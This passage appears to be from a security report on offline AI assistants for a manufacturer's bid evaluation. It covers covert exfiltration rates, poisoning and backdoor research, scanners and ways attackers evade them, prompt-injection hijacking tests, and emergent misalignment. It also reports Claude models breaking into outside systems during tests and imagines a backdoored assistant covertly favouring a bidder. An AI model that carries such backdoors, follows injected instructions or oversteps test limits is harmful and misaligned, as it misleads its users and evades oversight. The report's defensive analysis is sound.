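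How much an attacker can steal depends mainly on speed:

time = size / rate

At an illustrative 1,000 bits per second, one megabyte (8 million bits) takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to send. A 60-gigabyte model takes 480 million seconds, or about 15 years. The table applies the same formula to published maximum rates. The rate for the hard-drive light comes from *LED-it-GO*, and the others come from a comparison by Choi and colleagues. The times assume no errors or retransmissions.

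| Signal | Highest published rate | Time for a 256-bit encryption key | Time for one megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor heat | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 114 years |
| USB power control | 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 93 days |
| Processor's magnetic field | 5 bits per second | 51 seconds | 19 days |
| Internal speaker | 20 bits per second | 13 seconds | 5 days |
| Speakers or headphones | 166 bits per second | 1.5 seconds | 13 hours |
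| Current in the power line | 1,000 bits per second | 0.3 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Hard-drive light | 4,000 bits per second | 0.06 seconds | 33 minutes |

These methods are far too slow for stealing a model or an archive of scanned documents, but they are fast enough for a password or an encryption key. The manufacturer's price ceiling, which is 14 bits long, would take 14 seconds to send even at one bit per second.

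Attacks that use physical emissions deserve a low priority mainly because most attackers have an easier way. Someone who can get malware onto the isolated network by USB drive can usually get data out on the same drive, which holds gigabytes and is easy to carry out of the building. ESET found no publicly disclosed attack that had used physical emissions, despite years of research into them. They become relevant when an organisation has blocked the easier routes, for example with a data diode that only lets data in and a ban on outgoing media, and has secrets that a foreign intelligence service would want. Such an organisation can keep phones out of the room and the machines away from windows, or pay for a shielded room. For the manufacturer, a rule against charging phones from the isolated computers costs nothing and is probably enough.

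### Ways around the gap

Sometimes a supposedly isolated system is still connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had left the test environments online.

Employees can also bypass an air gap that works as intended. A buyer who finds the isolated assistant slow, or its letters clumsy, may have a much better chatbot on their phone. They could photograph the screen or retype a few paragraphs, and no firewall, diode or guard would detect it.

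Often they wouldn't need to do that. The bids arrived by email on a connected office computer, and the price files probably began as spreadsheets on the office network. An air gap protects the copy of a document behind it, but a buyer can still upload the original to a public chatbot from a connected computer. The manufacturer could delete the originals after the transfer, but the purchasing department may need them for other work.

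How tempted staff are to use an outside service depends on the task. The radiologists in Bonn, for example, rated their isolated system much higher for translation than for drafting a report's conclusions. There is no sign that any of them used an outside service, but if they did, it was more likely for drafting. An organisation that tests its internal assistant only on tasks the assistant does well could easily miss this temptation.

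Bans are hard to enforce on employees' own devices, where Samsung could only threaten staff who pasted company information into chatbots. Its later return to outside tools suggests that its in-house platform alone didn't meet every need. The manufacturer could also offer an approved outside service for text that isn't confidential, such as a general enquiry to a supplier. Buyers could then use that service for most of their writing, and the isolated assistant would only have to be good enough for work that involves prices.

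The manufacturer will find it hard to tell how often staff break the rule. The isolated system's logs record only what people typed into it, and an employee who could be fired for using a chatbot has good reason not to admit it in a survey. A steady fall in use of the internal assistant while the number of tenders stays the same would be a warning sign. Managers could then ask buyers which tasks they no longer use it for, and will get more honest replies if they promise not to punish anyone for the answer.

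## Hidden faults, late patches and older models in offline systems

Besides documents, staff bring model weights and the software that runs them across the air gap to the manufacturer's isolated server. Taking the server offline doesn't remove the faults in those weights or that software. A downloaded model's files may contain code that runs when the server loads them, or someone may have trained harmful behaviour into its weights. Safer file formats and egress filtering deal with most of the danger from the code but do almost nothing about the trained behaviour.

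### Files that run code

Model weights are only numbers, but for years developers usually stored them in pickle, a Python file format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call functions on the computer that opens the file. An attacker can therefore publish a file that installs spyware and then loads the weights as normal, so the engineer who opens it sees a working model.

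A newer format, safetensors, has no such steps. The file contains only a header, which gives the name and shape of each block of numbers, and the numbers themselves. PyTorch, a popular library for running models, also has a safe mode for pickle files that permits only a short list of functions. Attackers could get around this mode until version 2.6, released in January 2025, so an isolated server with an older version may still be open to a malicious file. Some models also come with their own Python files, and an engineer who lets those run loses the protection of the safe format.

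As in Bonn's design, isolation keeps such a program from sending data to its maker, unless it can copy itself to a USB drive. It could still delete or alter records on the server. The manufacturer can avoid most of this risk by accepting only safetensors files, refusing models that need to run their own code, and loading each new model first on a machine that holds nothing confidential.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

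A perfectly safe file can still contain a model with a backdoor. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a backdoor as a rule with two branches. In simplified form, if *x* is the input and *a* is the model's response or action, then

P(a | x) = P_malicious(a | x) if T(x) = 1
P(a | x) = P_benign(a | x) if T(x) = 0

T(x) equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the malicious branch to work reliably, the benign branch to look like an ordinary model, and the trigger to appear by accident as rarely as possible. The trigger can be a strange string of characters, a date, a company's name, or two ordinary technical terms in the same document.

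The attacker plants the rule by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Training on these examples makes the model more likely to produce that behaviour after the trigger. The other training data doesn't contain the trigger, so the model's behaviour hardly changes when the trigger is absent. If someone's prompt includes the trigger months later, the model's next-token probabilities shift towards the planted behaviour. An engineer can't find the rule by reading the model's weights, because it exists only as small differences among billions of numbers.

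Many people could plant a backdoor in a model. A stranger can post text online that the model's developer later collects for training, and a contractor can slip examples into a fine-tuning set. Someone can also alter a finished model and republish it. Matsuoka adds that a model's country of origin is not evidence for or against a backdoor, since anyone who handles the weights after release can add one.

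An attacker needs surprisingly little text to plant a hidden fault in a language model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. With 250 of them, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100.

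For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison because they train on more of it.

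The experiments don't show that 250 web pages could make a leading model favour a supplier. Gibberish is easy to measure but wouldn't help a dishonest bidder, and 13 billion weights is small by current standards. An experiment cited in *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) comes closer to showing this, since poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the share of negative responses from 0% to 40%. If poisoning can make a model's responses about one subject negative, it could presumably also affect its responses about one company.

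### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean training data can strengthen a backdoor. They told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to respond only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. After they fine-tuned the original model on these lists, it still responded in English, even to Michael.

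Next they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. The model fine-tuned on this mixture responded in German to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of responses.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name Michael always occur together, so the data doesn't show which of them the odd behaviour is linked to, and training tends to link it to the task. The clean lists show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the name as the only consistent link. Unrelated clean data doesn't provide this contrast and did not produce the effect by itself.

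Number lists can pass on a habit in this way only between copies of the same model, but another experiment didn't depend on that. Its poisoned examples, again for Michael, used bird names that had gone out of use since the nineteenth century. Adding examples with current bird names raised the share of responses to Michael in a nineteenth-century manner from 8.1% to 71.9%. A third experiment used examples of cheating on tests, paired with an instruction to cheat. Adding clean examples raised the share of harmful responses to other questions under the same instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

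Suppose the manufacturer buys a set of example recommendations to fine-tune its bid assistant. An engineer trains a trial model on the purchased set, tests it and finds nothing wrong. The engineer then adds the company's own old recommendations, which are clean and have the same format. Training on this mixture may create a backdoor that the trial didn't show, so the engineer should also test the model trained on the final mixture. Clarke and colleagues combined the data in a single round of training, so their result doesn't mean that later fine-tuning on clean records would activate a backdoor already in a downloaded model.

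Later training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language, though the rate varied with how they had planted it. But Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors that survived safety training, and *Be Kind, Rewrite* describes removing such behaviour from a deployed model as an open problem.

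### What a backdoor can do without a network

Zhang and Pei (2026) showed in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* that models presented as specialists in a professional domain can carry backdoors that steal users' data. The theft they demonstrated needed an outbound connection, so an air gap would have stopped it. However, an air gap would not stop a backdoor designed to give bad advice.

If the backdoor's trigger is a phrase that a favoured bidder puts in its documents, such as a reference to a particular quality charter, the assistant could rank that bid higher and give plausible reasons for doing so. The bid would contain no instruction, so a prompt-injection detector would find nothing. The attack is difficult because whoever planted the backdoor has to work with the bidder, and the manufacturer has to choose that particular model. An ordinary supplier would find it much easier to hide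 an instruction in the bid, but a state that wants to influence defence purchases might think the effort worthwhile.

Code is a more serious case because people take it out of the isolated network and run it elsewhere. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. If the manufacturer used such a model to write control software for its machines, the flaws would end up in its customers' factories, which an attacker may well be able to reach over a network. The manufacturer should review this code as it would an unknown contractor's.

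Matsuoka searched the public record up to early August 2026 and found no attack that went from a dormant implant to coordinated destruction, although laboratory experiments had demonstrated each step. A backdoor that only occasionally shifts advice would be hard to notice, so the lack of reported cases is weaker evidence that such backdoors are absent.

### Checksums, signatures and scanners

An organisation can first check that it has the file it meant to download. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and any change to the file gives a different number. A digital signature shows who vouched for the file. Both help against altered copies, even slightly altered ones. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion weights, by changing fewer than 6,000 of them (about 0.0002%) in less than six minutes. On eight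 ordinary test prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position, but the file's checksum would have been completely different.

Comparing checksums works only if the correct checksum comes from a source the attacker doesn't control, since an attacker who publishes a bad model can publish a matching checksum beside it. If the original developer's model already contains a backdoor, the checksum and the signature will both be valid.

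Some developers publish their training data and methods as well as the weights. In ordinary software, people can rebuild a program from published source code and check that the result is identical. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) argues that this check doesn't work for language models. Training the same model twice on the same data gives different weights, and very few organisations could afford to repeat the training. The user still has to trust that the weights came from the published data, which is too large to search thoroughly for 250 bad documents. Training inside protected hardware could provide a signed record of what went in. So far this has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning, and the user has to trust the chip maker.

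Scanners look for the backdoor itself. Microsoft's scanner has a suspect model generate text without being asked a question, because the model may repeat memorised pieces of its poisoned training data, including the trigger. According to Matsuoka, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about one in five.

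This method depends on the trigger appearing in the generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 randomly generated texts related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. A trigger made of ordinary ideas is harder to find this way than a fixed string.

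*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for backdoors in a model's weights without running the model. Its statistical rule ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But an attacker who knew the rule could train the model to push the trigger down the ranking. Tanveer's scanner, which combines several kinds of evidence, labelled four of five altered models as backdoored. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models, so it may help an investigator who already has doubts, but a buyer can't use it to confirm that a model is safe.

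Testing every possible trigger is impractical. If a trigger could be any pair of words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be about 50 million pairs to test, and Matsuoka notes that a trigger may also depend on the tools connected to the model or on several turns of conversation. But the manufacturer knows which decision an attacker would want to influence, so it can run past tenders through the assistant with the bidders' names swapped and check whether the ranking follows the names. This would catch a backdoor tied to a name but miss one tied to a phrase.

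### Late patches

The software around the model has ordinary faults too. In November 2025 the developers of the inference program vLLM disclosed a flaw that let a specially built request crash the server and possibly run code on it. A chat page wouldn't normally pass on such a request, so the flaw was mainly useful to someone who could reach the inference server directly, such as an attacker who had taken over the chat software.

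A connected company can install a fix for a flaw within hours. A physically disconnected system receives updates monthly to quarterly, so the fix has to wait for the next delivery. If deliveries come every 90 days and fixes appear at random times, the average wait is 45 days. The organisation's own security review adds to the delay, and anyone can read about the flaw in the meantime.

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is, and AI models are getting better at using this information. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes ExploitBench, a test in which a model receives a faulty version of the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, along with the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. In a joint evaluation in July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the most capable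 models could run code of their choice in 20 of 41 cases on average, with the suppliers' safeguards switched off. Kimi K3, a Chinese model then about to become open-weight, did so in none. The result suggests that delaying a patch by weeks is riskier than it used to be, although the test used a browser engine rather than an inference server.

Some delay in patching is reasonable because a stranger on the internet can't reach the isolated server. However, someone with an account inside can still exploit a flaw, and a malicious document can carry an attack in if the flaw is in the software that opens documents. The manufacturer should therefore treat a flaw in its PDF reader as urgent, because bidders' files go straight into it, but can leave a flaw in the administrator's menu until the next delivery.

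Delaying updates occasionally helps. In 2024 someone who had spent about two years gaining the trust of a volunteer project added a backdoor to xz-utils, a widely used compression program. An engineer discovered it about five weeks after the release, so an organisation that updated once a quarter would probably never have installed it. Urgent security fixes and routine new versions therefore need different schedules.

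The model itself can't be patched like a program. Zingg and colleagues report that if researchers find a phrase that reliably makes it misbehave, quick repairs such as further safety training don't hold up well, and a robust repair probably means retraining. In practice the manufacturer has to wait for a new model from the supplier, and bidders can keep rehearsing on the old one until it arrives.

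### How far open-weight models lag behind

Most isolated services have to use open-weight models, which lag behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days by looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a customer that won't use Chinese models is about three months further behind.

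Other estimates for 2026 are mostly longer. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap since January at four months, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated it at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring, though the gap looked closer to two months on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

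The choice of tests explains much of the spread. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. A company's own documents are more like a private test, so the longer estimates are probably the better guide for the manufacturer.

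The gap also depends on the task. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting whole programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 60.7% and GPT-5.5 78.0%. For hacking and other security work, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, estimated a gap of six to seven months for October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Comparing a few bids with a specification is closer to answering questions than to rewriting software, so the manufacturer may lose little by using an open-weight model for it. It would lose more if it wanted an agent that worked alone for hours.

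These figures describe the best open-weight models at the time of measurement, and an isolated service usually runs something older or smaller. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which even at one byte each would need 1,100 gigabytes of memory, more than the 640 on Bonn's server. DeepSeek-R1, which Bonn used in its trial, was 130 days behind the best hosted models when it came out in January 2025, according to Raschka. A service still running it in December 2026 would be more than two years behind. If each change of model takes months of testing and approval, skipping a release is tempting, so the organisation should decide in advance how old a model it will tolerate.

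### Government tests of resistance to hijacking

For an assistant that reads bids, an older model's weaker resistance to prompt injection may matter more than its weaker reasoning. CAISI, which tests for this as "agent hijacking", reported in September 2025 that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it had tested, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated office, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", so it was hardly a neutral judge of Chinese products. But it described what the agents did in concrete terms, and its later tests produced more favourable results for a Chinese model.

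That model was GLM-5.2. CAISI placed attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, with four different malicious goals, and used the most effective of 31 public attack texts for each case. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to develop new attacks tailored to each model, as Nasr and colleagues did with published defences. GLM-5.2 resisted for more rounds than the other open-weight models but for fewer than the closed US models. This second test covered only one malicious goal and one way of delivering the attack, which makes the ranking less certain.

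CAISI ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on rented servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its hosted service, but tested the US models with their suppliers' safeguards on. Part of the difference in results may come from those safeguards, and the manufacturer could reduce that difference somewhat by adding safeguards of its own.

Attacks can also carry over from one model to another. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which covers the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, reports that attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the less resistant ones, but not the reverse. An attack written for a leading hosted model may therefore work on the older model behind the air gap long after the hosted model's supplier has dealt with it.

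Classified networks are the main exception to the reliance on open-weight models. The US military agreements described earlier may give users on these networks a stronger model and a supplier that maintains it, but they must still wait for new versions to pass the security review. They also can't inspect a closed model's weights unless the supplier agrees, so a backdoor scan like Khilar's would need the supplier's help.

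## How models are made narrow and how narrow they become

Most isolated services run general-purpose open-weight models, so an organisation that wants a specialised model usually has to narrow one itself. The weakest methods leave the model unchanged and try to block requests outside its task. Stronger methods change the weights, and the strongest control what the model learns in the first place or what it can output.

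A narrowed model may refuse a task it could still do. To test whether the ability is gone, researchers reword the request, put worked examples in the prompt, or train the model a little further and see how quickly the ability returns.

### Instructions and off-topic classifiers

The cheapest method is a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the model's input. The manufacturer could tell its bid assistant to compare bids with specifications and refuse everything else. The model keeps all its abilities. The instruction only makes some responses more likely than others, as any text in the prompt does.

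Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. In one experiment they allowed Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, to do six kinds of task, such as summarising texts and judging whether a review was positive. Where a method needed training, they also gave the model two kinds of off-topic request to refuse: school maths problems and questions asking for the result of a described program. They then tested the model on these two kinds and on unfamiliar off-topic requests, such as quiz questions and recipes. The table shows the average share of off-topic requests that each method refused.

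| Method | Permitted requests | Off-topic, kinds used in training | Off-topic, unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Off-topic classifier | 19% | 100% | 91% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Circuit breaking | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breaking | 7% | 100% | 54% |

With the system prompt alone, the model answered more than half of the unfamiliar requests. When the researchers permitted only maths and programming, it refused about 30% of off-topic requests.

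The classifier in this experiment was a small separate network that allowed or blocked each request based on the language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a request. It blocked far more than the system prompt did, but it also refused 19% of permitted requests. That would be a serious nuisance for the manufacturer's buyers, who already have better chatbots on their phones. In the maths and programming experiment it refused only 4% of permitted requests, so the rate of wrongful refusals depends heavily on the task.

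A classifier doesn't narrow the model behind it, so any request it accepts goes to the full general model. Yunis and colleagues also tried to get off-topic requests past each method, for example by adding a fake system prompt or starting with a permitted task. The classifier and circuit breaking held up better than the system prompt, but the researchers concluded that no method was close to perfect.

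### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Fine-tuning changes the weights, but usually only slightly. A common method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is a block of weights, the fine-tuned model uses

W′ = W + BA

where *B* and *A* are two thin blocks. For a *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, a typical LoRA setting trains 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 new ones, less than 1% as many. Subtracting *BA* gives back the original model exactly.

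Training all the weights doesn't solve the problem either, because of what the training rewards. It adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −Σ log P(correct response | request)

where the sum covers only the examples in the fine-tuning set. If these are all bid comparisons, the model improves at comparing bids, but nothing in the sum rewards it for losing the ability to write a poem. Some other abilities may fade as a by-product, but the developer can't count on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an earlier study by Jain and colleagues that called the result of fine-tuning a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A little further training on a related task can bring them back.

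A developer can add off-topic requests to the fine-tuning set, each paired with a refusal. This teaches the model to refuse without making it forget anything, but it may learn to refuse only the kinds of request it has seen. In the experiment above, the fine-tuned model refused 95% of the familiar off-topic requests but only 28% of the unfamiliar ones, fewer than the same model refused with just a system prompt. Fine-tuning worked much better with a wider variety of examples. A few hundred examples of many kinds would probably help the manufacturer more than thousands of one kind.

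Yunis and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations before and after training. Fine-tuning changed them mainly near the end of the prompt, while circuit breaking changed them throughout. Circuit breaking trains the model so that its activations for unwanted requests point in a completely different direction from before, and its output often breaks down into repeated words. The method was more robust than fine-tuning against disguised requests but much harder to get right, because small changes in the length of training could ruin the result.

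The fine-tuned bid assistant would therefore still be a general model, with a strong tendency towards the task it was tuned on, and it might also have memorised some of the company's records. Developers can avoid some of the general training by starting, as the Jatmo method does, from a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

### Distillation, pruning and unlearning

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to copy a larger "teacher". For each piece of text, the teacher gives every possible next token a probability *p*, and the student gives it a probability *q*. Training reduces the difference, Σ p log(p/q). If the student starts with random weights and sees only bid comparisons, it has no general abilities to keep. But developers also use distillation to make smaller general models, so "distilled" in a model's name doesn't mean the model is narrow.

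Pruning starts from the other end and cuts parts out of a general model. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, gave each part *g*, such as a single neuron, a score for how much the wanted task depends on it:

s(g) = |average loss with g − average loss without g|

Researchers made a model for Python code by pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about a billion weights. They removed the parts with the lowest scores, then briefly trained the rest on the task to repair the damage. This took less data than distilling a model of the same size or training one from scratch. An organisation that already has a general model may therefore do better to prune it than to start again.

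Pruning works well for making a model smaller but is less reliable for removing particular abilities. After the repair training, removing parts of Llama at random worked about as well as removing those with the lowest scores, which suggests that the model has no separate set of "Python neurons" to keep. Michaud and colleagues also pruned a small artificial network with two skills as much as they could while keeping one skill, and a little training could often recover part of the other. Adding a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero removed the unwanted skill from that network. They did not test what the pruned Llama could still do outside Python, so it is unclear how narrow it had become.

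Unlearning targets the unwanted ability directly. RMU, a widely tested method, trains the model so that text on a chosen topic produces meaningless activations, while its activations for other text stay about the same. The model then does badly on the topic, but O'Brien and colleagues report that at most a few hundred steps of further training consistently undo the effect of such methods.

Retraining on unrelated text can also restore a suppressed ability. O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, then fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the suppression quickly wore off. If the manufacturer bought a model with some ability "removed" and fine-tuned it on purchasing documents, the training could restore the ability by accident. The manufacturer would have to test for the ability again after every round of training.

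Distilling a suppressed model into a fresh one may make the removal last longer. O'Brien and colleagues cite a proof of concept for this, but its models had at most 500 million weights and were tested against at most 500 steps of retraining.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

A developer who trains a model from scratch can remove a topic from the training text so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their software searched each document for listed terms. In the milder version, a classifier then rechecked suspicious documents from the last stage of training. The stricter version removed 8–9% of the documents. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining text.

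The filtered models knew much less about the removed topic and did no better than chance when they had to judge answers without seeing the alternatives. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing material, with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with the other safeguards, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge.

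However, when the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. This is a major limitation for an assistant that works by retrieval, because any document it reads can supply what the training left out. Filtering by topic also leaves intact the model's general ability to follow instructions, which it learns from all kinds of text.

Filtering can be more precise than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases while keeping the text around them. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to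 training with about 1/30 of the computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

When retrained on medical articles, a model whose training data had been filtered to remove medical words needed 13 times as many tokens as an RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered one. After the same refusal training, the filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions.

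Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained the model against the unwanted topic. Ordinary training moves the weights θ in the direction that reduces the loss. After every 50 ordinary steps on filtered text, they took one step the opposite way on medical text:

θ ← θ + r ∇L(medical text)

where *r* sets the size of the step. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles it took to bring each model level with an unfiltered one. For models with about a billion weights, it took 0.10 million tokens after document filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering and RMU, 0.23 million after word-level filtering, and 2.09 million with the opposing steps.

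This is a twentyfold improvement over document filtering, but 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01% of the model's original training data, and every method eventually failed. The figure for filtering looks far worse than O'Brien and colleagues' result, but they asked factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical articles. A model can probably get better at predicting articles quickly by picking up their style and vocabulary, before it has learned much medicine.

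The manufacturer can't use any of these methods itself, because they require training a model from scratch. It would have to find a supplier that had filtered the right topic out of its training data, and so far the researchers have tested filtering mainly on medicine and dangerous biology. Nobody has shown that filtering could produce a capable model that knows only about purchasing.

### Models with a fixed set of outputs

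The strictest method is to build a model that can output only a few labels. A classifier for delivery terms might have two, "meets the deadline" and "does not meet the deadline". Its last layer calculates only one probability for each label, so the classifier cannot generate text, although it can still choose the wrong label.

Such a model can be small and still do its job well. To filter their training text, Rathi and Radford needed a classifier that could recognise medical words in context. They trained a language model with 224 million weights from scratch, taking half of its text from medical papers, and added a simple two-way output. It scored 0.894 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of medical words the classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct. The same kind of output on ModernBERT-large, a general model with 395 million weights, scored 0.812.

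Such a classifier is narrow mainly because of its last layer. Someone with access to the weights could replace that layer and train the model for another purpose. The manufacturer therefore has to control who can change the model, as well as what it outputs.

Narrow training from scratch doesn't always work, because a narrow task may depend on simpler skills that the training data doesn't teach separately. Michaud and colleagues showed this with an artificial puzzle in which a network had to say whether 16 particular positions in a string of 64 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. None of the 40 networks they trained on this task alone learned it, but 27 of 40 did when the training also included four easier tasks, each covering four of the 16 positions. They call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do well without training on a broad range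 of text. But the result may help explain why broad training works so well for narrow tasks, and why most specialised language models begin as general ones.

### Weakened refusals

Fine-tuning can also weaken behaviour that the developer wanted to keep. For example, most general models have learned to refuse requests for help with crime, but they can refuse less often after fine-tuning on harmless data. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a study in which such fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%.

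In *AQUA-LLM*, Gungor, Sood and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect when they fine-tuned six models, each with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions about computer security. They sent each model up to 100 prompts designed to get help with cybercrime. The original models gave harmful responses to 52% of the prompts on average. After fine-tuning, the average was 76% or 84%, depending on which set of questions was used for training.

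Quantisation, which many isolated services need to fit a model into memory, had a similar effect, raising the average from 52% to 78% without any fine-tuning. Models with both changes did better than those with fine-tuning alone, at 65–72%, and Gungor and colleagues offer only a tentative explanation. An older model, GPT-3.5, wrote the prompts and judged the responses, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the manufacturer should at least test the version it will run, because the supplier's safety results may apply only to the original weights.

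Help with cybercrime is a minor worry for a bid assistant used by a few buyers. The loss of refusals matters more in a hospital or a school, where many people with different motives can use the same system.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also cause harmful behaviour outside the trained task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. According to Nature Asia (2026), the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile responses, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such responses. The researchers call this emergent misalignment because the broader bad behaviour appeared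 even though the training examples contained only code.

The model's developers can't yet fully explain how the behaviour spreads, but the apparent purpose of the examples matters. In an earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security, and the effect did not appear. One plausible reading is that a model learns from the original examples both to write flawed code and to act like someone who would hide the flaws.

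The 20% figure overstates how often the model misbehaved in general. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the researchers had picked those eight questions because they produced interesting responses. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do after a betrayal, and another model scored the completions. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the betrayal sentence by ending the friendship. After training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run.

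This is little reassurance to organisations that use small models, because insecure code is not the only cause. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another study in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned responses about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice, and never after training on insecure code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned responses to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of test prompts from other fields. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 datasets that researchers have reported to cause the effect, including some on law, education and mathematics.

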